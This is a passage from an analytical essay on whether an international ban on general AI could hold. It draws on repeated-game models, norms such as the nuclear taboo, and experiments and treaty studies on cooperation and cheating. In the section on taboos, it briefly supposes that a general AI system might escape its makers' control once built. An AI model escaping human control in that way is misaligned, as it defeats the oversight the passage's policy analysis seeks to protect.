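With T at 3.2, even a weak norm is useful. A cost of 0.3 would cut what each country in Gan's example must spend on monitoring from 0.86 to 0.53, and the ban would still be workable at month 24 instead of failing at month 18.9. With T at 10, the same norm makes almost no difference.

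How well a norm deters cheating also depends on whether it works through guilt or through other countries' outrage. A leader can feel guilty about a secret programme, but other countries' outrage begins only when they find out. If the state has won lasting control by then, it might not care what they think.

A norm can sustain a ban by changing expectations, even if it changes no payoffs. In the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.367, keeping the ban was worthwhile for State A only if it was at least 70% sure that State B would keep it until someone broke it. A norm that raised A's confidence from 50% to 80% would therefore save the ban. Changing expectations would not be enough in a single unwatched round, because A does better by racing whatever it expects B to do.

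Payoff models have no good way to represent a norm that stops governments from considering a breakout. The modeller lists the options and assigns each a value, so a large enough prize can outweigh any finite cost. If nobody in a government considers a breakout, nobody compares T with C, and the size of T is irrelevant. A modeller could make the cost infinite, but that would only restate that the government never breaks the ban. It would not explain why the government stopped considering a breakout or what might make it start again.

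We can partly test this difference. If people weigh a norm against the gain from breaking it, more of them should favour breaking it as that gain rises. If the norm keeps them from considering the option at all, the gain should make no difference.

### Do states obey treaties because they promised to?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their treaties. Governments lack the resources to keep reassessing the pros and cons of every agreement, so officials follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes to violate it openly has to make a strong case. Long negotiations also help produce treaties that suit their signatories. Finally, governments accept a duty to keep their word. Chayes and Chayes infer this from the care governments take over a treaty's wording, which would make little sense if they did not expect it to bind anyone.

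They give the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. A new Soviet defence system that breached the treaty would have provoked hostility on every issue, whereas the same system would have provoked only a limited American response if there had been no treaty. Here the promise itself lowers the payoff from building the system, as n does in the table. But the United States gave the required notice and left the treaty in 2002, which freed it to build the defences it had promised not to build.

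Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can prove that states generally tend to comply with treaties. They treat this claim as a useful assumption, and they think the opposing claim, that states comply only when it suits them, is equally unprovable.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but think this is because most treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

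Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Both countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. To sustain a 5% cut, each must threaten to suspend the treaty for two periods after a violation. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as cuts deepen.

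The history of arms control partly supports Downs and colleagues. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and several members broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. But the treaties signed around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts to missiles and warheads without any provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was then collapsing, so it is hard to know what would have happened without those treaties.

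A ban on general AI would require a large change in behavior from any state that was trying to build it, so good compliance with less demanding treaties is weak evidence that states would keep this one.

Barrett shows that a duty to obey treaties would not be enough even if every state accepted it. He assumes that states always comply with the treaties they have signed, and still finds that few sign a demanding treaty. International law has a norm that states should keep their agreements, but no norm that they should join them. In the main version of his model, the norm of obedience adds no cooperation.

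That model leaves out secret violations, where the norm could help a ban most. A member that felt bound by its signature would need less watching. But the norm would not restrain a state that never signed, or one that gave twelve months' notice and left.

### Norms that a whole community enforces

States can also help punish a violation that did not directly harm them. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) studies players who keep changing partners, so a cheat may never meet the same victim again. If each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a fixed rule, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that benefits them all.

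Under a ban, the label could be good standing in the treaty. A state that turned inspectors away would lose it, and no member would then sell that state advanced chips. The rule would also have to let a member that cut off an offender keep its own good standing.

Without labels, players may know only how their own partners have treated them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe in *Sustaining Cooperation* how large groups can then rely on contagion, in which one player's cheating leads others to stop cooperating, and so on through the group. Fear of starting this can deter cheating, but it would be a dangerous way to protect a ban, because a single violation or mistaken suspicion could lead to a general race. A trusted public record of who was complying would let members punish only the violator.

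Like other punishments that come afterwards, losing good standing would deter lesser violations better than a breakout that might win lasting control.

### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald points out that nuclear states have held back even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, as the United States did in Vietnam and Britain did in the Falklands. Deterrence, the usual explanation, does not cover these cases. She concludes that a norm against nuclear use is necessary, though not sufficient, to explain the restraint. In her account, the norm restrains leaders and also changes how people classify weapons. Nuclear weapons, which many officials had once seen as ordinary weapons with a bigger explosion, became "weapons of mass destruction" that no civilised state would use first.

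To test how strongly the public holds this norm, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. When a conventional strike was just as likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use seemed mainly worried about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to the reasoning of a repeated game than to a taboo.

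Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a more extreme choice. The United States could continue a ground invasion of Iran that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians. According to their summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56% preferred the bombing when it was nuclear, and 67% of another group preferred it when it was conventional but just as deadly. The abstract of an earlier Stanford University talk with the same title as the 2017 paper (CISAC, 2016) adds that 60% approved of the nuclear attack whether it killed 100,000 civilians or two million.

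In this experiment, making the weapon nuclear reduced support by 11 percentage points. The norm therefore looks like a modest deterrent, and it did not rule out nuclear use for most respondents. They were also not weighing consequences carefully, since a 20-fold increase in civilian deaths made no difference to approval.

These results do not refute Tannenwald, whose evidence concerns leaders. Unlike leaders, people answering a survey have no advisers or allies to argue with them and will not be responsible for any deaths. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, report that when Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with variations that brought in law and ethics, the norm against targeting civilians had a significant effect. But a researcher writing in Lawfare found that 37–54% of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use against targets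 that had no nuclear weapons, even when another country carried it out.

Goddard and Larkin argue that both camps treat norms as more fixed than they are, since people keep arguing about what a norm forbids. A government with small, accurate nuclear weapons could claim that using them would spare civilians and so respect the laws of war. Under a ban on general AI, a government might similarly claim that its new system was only a collection of narrow tools.

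### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and edited embryos

The norm against chemical weapons is older and has survived many violations. Richard Price's book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces it to 1899, when governments at The Hague promised not to use poison gas shells, which then had little military value. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War anyway, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use again. Price argues that armies later held back partly because the early promises had put gas in a category of its own, and using it always needed a special justification. In his view, the cruelty of gas and its limited military value do not fully explain the restraint.

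In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Deterrence was probably part of the reason, since Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not easily reply in kind. Iraq used it against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and used sarin again in 2017. The norm against chemical weapons still leads other countries to condemn such attacks, but it has not stopped governments from considering them.

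The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned developing and possessing the weapons. Revulsion against deliberately spreading disease was widespread, but the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The norm did not restrain the Soviet government or convince its scientists that the other side was complying.

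The closest case to a taboo on a civilian technology is the norm against heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world, including more than a hundred in China, condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The reaction showed other scientists that an open violation could end a career. But it came after the births, and He Jiankui had expected recognition for the work. By 2025, American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing, so the norm may weaken as the technique becomes safer and more profitable.

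### A taboo on use or on development?

The nuclear taboo forbids using a weapon that nine states possess. A government can own nuclear weapons for decades and comply by doing nothing, and everyone would know if it used one. A ban on general AI needs a norm against development, because the system might escape its makers' control as soon as they built it.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, blurs the difference between not using a weapon and not building one. He answers doubts about international cooperation by noting that people had the same doubts about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that nobody has detonated one in conflict since 1945. Several countries built nuclear weapons during that period.

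Norms may still have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once expected to acquire them as a matter of course, and that few people in such countries think this way now. Alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably contributed too, so it is hard to say how much of the change the norm caused.

The table compares these norms with one against general AI.

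| What the norm forbids | Can others see a violation? | Commercial value | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear weapons | Yes, at once | None | No use in war since 1945 |
| Using chemical weapons | Usually | None | Several states have used them |
| Developing biological weapons | Hard to tell from medical research | None for the weapons | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Heritable gene editing | Only if someone reveals it | Some, and possibly growing | At least three births |
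| Developing general AI | Harder as training gets cheaper | Very large | No ban yet |

Violators have been exposed more reliably under norms against using weapons than under norms against developing them. Violations of a ban on general AI would be hard to see, and general AI would have a commercial value that none of those weapons had.

### What would help or hinder a taboo on general AI?

A taboo is easier to keep if everyone can tell when someone has broken it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can agree on "no gas" more easily than on "some gas", because any amount short of none invites argument about where to stop. A ban on general AI would have to permit some AI. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is precise, but nothing visibly changes when a training run passes it. A committee would also have to lower the limit as methods improved, which would make it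 harder for people to feel horror when someone exceeded it.

Existing AI makes this harder still, because people who use AI every day may see a more capable system as an improved version of something familiar. Most people had never used anything similar to embryo editing. A taboo could also have what Tannenwald calls permissive effects, in which a norm against one thing protects others from criticism. She suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons may have made conventional ones seem more acceptable. A taboo on superintelligence might likewise make any system just short of it seem safe, including one that could automate AI research.

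Fear is the most promising basis for a taboo. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Institute's statement of October 2025 drew support from people who agree on little else, including Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Miotti says that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had called for binding limits on superintelligence by June 2026.

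But the 64% wanted proof of safety first, and people who hold a taboo do not usually set such a condition. The question also left out the choice a government would face. Polls had shown declining approval of the bombing of Hiroshima, and some scholars took this as a sign of a nuclear taboo. Sagan and Valentino challenged that reading by asking people to weigh a nuclear attack against the lives of American soldiers. A comparable poll on AI would ask whether the United States should hold back even if China might be building superintelligence in secret, and support could be much lower than 64%.

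Developers do not yet treat the goal as shameful. They advertise it openly, including to investors, which people who break a taboo rarely do. Sam Altman has described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company", although he has also called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A treaty could begin to change this by making the work illegal, but companies and their shareholders would have a strong interest in opposing it.

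An AI accident could create a stigma faster than argument could, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The accident would have to be frightening enough to change people's minds but small enough to recover from, and nobody can plan for that.

### A norm among researchers

Even if a norm could not restrain a government, it might influence the people the government needed for a breakout. Suppose a secret programme employs 200 people, and each independently has a small chance of reporting it before it succeeds. With T at 3.2, a 0.2% chance per person would bring the chance of timely detection to the required 32%. With T at 10, the chance per person would need to be 0.9%. Researchers would not all need to believe that building general AI is wrong for the norm to have this much effect.

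The Soviet biological programme shows the danger of relying on workers to report a breakout. It had far more than 200 workers, yet it ran for about fifteen years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Workers' decisions to report were not independent, since they all faced the same secrecy, propaganda and risk of punishment. Asylum for whistleblowers, which the draft by Scher and colleagues offers, would reduce some of that risk. Cheaper training would make exposure less likely, because a smaller team has fewer people who might talk. With 20 people instead of 200, each would need a 1.9% chance of reporting the programme to deter a breakout when T is 3.2, and an 8.6% chance when T is 10.

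## How well do these models predict what people and states do?

Nobody can test a ban on general AI before signing one, but experimenters have had thousands of people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and political scientists have compared hundreds of treaties. The experiments match the models more closely because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of another round.

### Why meeting the threshold is not enough

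*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and after each round, there was the same known chance of another. That chance serves as the discount factor. When a game ended, the players started a new one, usually with new partners.

The table gives statistical estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a game when the gain from cheating and the loss from being the only cooperator are each half of C − R. In the running example, the gain is 47% of C − R and the loss is 27%.

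| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With practice, people learn to cooperate when a game is likely to continue and to cheat when it is not. Governments negotiating a ban would be more like people playing their first game, who cooperate only about 14 percentage points more often when they expect the game to last much longer.

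Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the discount factor is at least (T − C)/(T − R). By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the first round when the chance of another round was below this threshold, and 49% did when it was at or above it. So the threshold matters, but about half the players still defected in the first round when cooperation could have been sustained.

One reason is that the threshold assumes each player is sure of the other. Suppose State A thinks State B is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to race in every round. If A keeps the ban, it gets C/(1 − δ) in the first case and S + δR/(1 − δ) in the second. If A races, it gets T + δR/(1 − δ) or R/(1 − δ). Keeping the ban is better on average when

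δ ≥ (T − C + R − S)/(T − S).

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it passes this test. In the running example, the test raises the threshold from 0.318 to 1.1/2.6, or 0.423. For a state that discounts the future by 5% a year, the punishment could then take about 17 years to arrive, instead of 23.

The ordinary threshold leaves out the payoff S, which can greatly change the stricter one. If being left behind were a disaster, with S at −2, the stricter threshold would rise to 0.712 while the ordinary one stayed at 0.318. Raising S to 0.9 would lower the stricter threshold to 0.348, but raising it above 1.0 would remove B's reason to race. With T at 10 and S at 0.6, the ordinary threshold is 0.833 and the stricter one is 0.840. They are so close because resisting such a large temptation already takes a lot of patience.

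Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation was possible but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game. When it was risk-dominant, 56% cooperated by the seventh game, but the rate varied widely. With a 7/8 chance of another round, 86% cooperated when being the only cooperator reduced a player's payoff by a third of C − R, but only about a third did when it reduced the payoff by 3.5 times C − R.

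These experiments test the effect of a relationship's chance of continuing better than they test the effect of patience. One study in the review compared players' patience with their behaviour and found no link. Leaders who care about the distant future might therefore be no more cooperative than others, though patience can make little difference in a laboratory game that ends within minutes.

### People are slower to punish than grim trigger

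Under grim trigger, one false alarm would end a ban for good. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle such errors. They recruited 384 people at a Harvard laboratory to play a repeated game, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In most sessions, the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The partner saw the resulting move but not whether the player had intended it.

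The table gives results for the payoffs that rewarded cooperation most, taken from the last four games of each session.

| Chance of an error | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Occasional errors did not reduce cooperation, because people made allowances for them. Many told the experimenters they had taken the first defection for a mistake. More frequent errors did reduce cooperation. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

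This is encouraging for disputes over ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power supply. But an opponent can exploit leniency. Tit-for-two-tats, a common strategy, punishes only after two defections in a row. In the running example, a state facing it could break the ban every other round without being punished, and its average payoff would be 2.85 instead of 2.5. If a single breakout could win lasting control, the ban would fail if other states waited for a second violation.

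In games where cooperation was an equilibrium, a minority of players also defected in every round, even though cooperative strategies earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that this minority was 14–23% of players when the chance of an error was 1/8 and 5% when it was 1/16. If a single breakout is enough to end a ban, even a few members who behave this way might end it.

The review by Dal Bó and Fréchette also describes a 2013 experiment by Embrey and colleagues, which tested Barrett's objection that players would rather cancel a punishment than carry it out. Pairs worked on a joint project, could discuss their plans, and saw only whether the project succeeded. The experimenters then added a middle level of effort. If players renegotiated as the theory assumes, this option would lower the most effort they could sustain from high to middle, but few people chose the middle level. Barrett's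 limit on cooperation may therefore be too pessimistic, although the limit is strictest for large groups and this experiment used pairs.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know exactly what each outcome is worth, but climate negotiators do not know how much warming would set off a catastrophe, and the makers of an AI ban would not know which system would be catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known danger point turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which groups usually manage to coordinate. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but when players did not know where the danger point lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

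A follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty about the tipping point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Players in groups of ten bought chips that stood for emission cuts. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought. If the group bought too few, every player lost €15.

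The rules show why doubt about the number of chips needed is so damaging. Suppose it could be anything from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Adding the €0.05 return makes the chip worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. At a price of €1, buying it is worthwhile for the group but not for the buyer. The table repeats this calculation for the other ranges, alongside the results for ten groups in each row.

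| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where the chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. The theory predicts this threshold well, but more than half the groups still failed where the chip was worth only slightly more than it cost.

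Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether groups unsure of how much money they needed to raise would do better if they learned more about the target partway through. They gave 240 people, in groups of six, ten rounds to pay into a common fund. When groups knew the target was $120, 90% reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% raised $120. That share was 40% among groups that learned halfway through that the target was between $84 and $156, and 70% among those that learned it was between $108 and $132. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups given the narrowest range paid the $132 that would have guaranteed reaching the target.

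AI developers could face the same problem each time they scale up. Suppose each of two states would lose 2.5 in a catastrophe, and a somewhat larger training run is worth 0.04 to the state that carries it out. If the danger could begin at any of the next 100 increases, each increase adds about 1% to the risk, which is an expected loss of 0.025 for each state. The state that goes ahead still gains 0.015, while the two together lose 0.01. If researchers narrowed the range to 50 increases, each one inside it would bring an expected loss of 0.05 for each state, and a state would stop before entering the range. Governments might therefore agree that a catastrophe is possible and still go ahead with each increase if they are too unsure where the danger begins.

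A treaty can avoid this by setting its own limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If other states responded to any training run above that limit, a violator would face a known threshold. *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, a summary of the 2012 experiment by the research network EfD, likewise advises negotiators to look for strategies other than fear of a natural threshold. But a run just over the treaty's limit would probably be harmless, so other states might not think it worth responding with a race or a military strike.

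### Rehearsing the race

Games that simulate the politics of AI are less controlled but closer to the subject. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had eight to twelve players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, teams chose policies and research projects, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decided the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

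Teams in only a few games agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and told it how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Hurried talks near the end of a game seldom produced a deal acceptable to both governments. No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

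In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. This fits the prediction that rivals would use sabotage or force against a breakout, but the attacks often made the outcome worse. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

Intelligence Rising cannot show how often real governments would cheat. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper with a colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Many players already worked on AI risk or were training to. Most were Europeans or Americans, and some of them had to guess how Chinese leaders would act. The game also has victory conditions and a last turn, and both reward cheating at the end. Still, concern about AI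 safety was common among the players and did not stop them from racing.

### What treaties reveal

Treaties have real stakes, but researchers can't assign them to states at random. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined the design of 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. About half include provisions for settling disputes, and these are more common where states have stronger reasons to cheat. This suggests that governments design treaties roughly in line with the models, but it doesn't show that the provisions work.

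Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined 224 earlier studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* to measure how well treaties work. They found consistent benefits only from treaties on trade and finance. In other fields, including security and the environment, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. If the same held for a ban on general AI, monitoring without enforcement would be a weak basis for it.

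Monitoring has a better record after wars. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied how long peace lasted after interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Peace lasted longer when the agreement included measures such as demilitarised zones and peacekeepers, even after allowing for other things that make renewed war likely. But ceasefire monitors look for troops and tanks, which are much easier to see than a training run.

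It is hard to tell whether exit clauses shorten a treaty's life, because the states that insist on one may already expect to need it. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from the more than 5,000 multilateral treaties registered since 1945, so states do leave, but not often. Koremenos found in earlier work that governments tend to choose limited terms when the future is uncertain, which an indefinite ban on a fast-changing technology would not do.

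The same problem affects every comparison between members and non-members, because states tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. Suppose that restraint is easy for 60 states and hard for 40, and that without a treaty 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would hold back. If 50 of the first group and five of the second sign a treaty that has no effect, 84% of members will hold back, compared with 36% of non-members.

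Political scientists have argued over a real case of this kind, the formal promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Simmons (2000) found that governments that had made the promise imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that most of the difference came from which governments made the promise. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) then compared similar governments and still found that the promise had an effect.

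Selection can also hide a clause's benefits. If negotiators add inspections mainly to agreements that are likely to fail, inspected treaties may last no longer than others even though the inspections help. Similarly, people who take medicine are often sicker than people who do not. So the failure of a few inspected treaties would not prove that inspections would be useless to a ban.

### How much carries over to AI

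The experiments are better evidence about what raises or lowers cooperation than about how much cooperation to expect between governments, because the percentages depend on conditions that a ban would not share. States, like the students in the experiments, would probably cooperate more if being cheated harmed them less, if the relationship were more likely to last and if they knew where the danger lay.

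Participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment earned $22 on average, including $10 for turning up, and a typical decision took them 1.3 seconds. Governments would take months and consult advisers, so they might make fewer careless mistakes. They could also plan a deception more carefully, and they would have much more to gain from it. A government acts through agencies, companies and parties that may disagree, whereas each participant in the experiment decided alone.

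Because the games were quick and repeated, students could also learn how common cooperation was among the other players. A student who was cheated lost a few cents and met a new partner within minutes. A state whose rival completed a breakout might never get another round to learn from.

None of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled let a successful cheater win permanent control. McBride and Skaperdas's experiment came closer, because the winner of a conflict kept the whole prize. In that experiment, a longer expected future encouraged conflict instead of cooperation.
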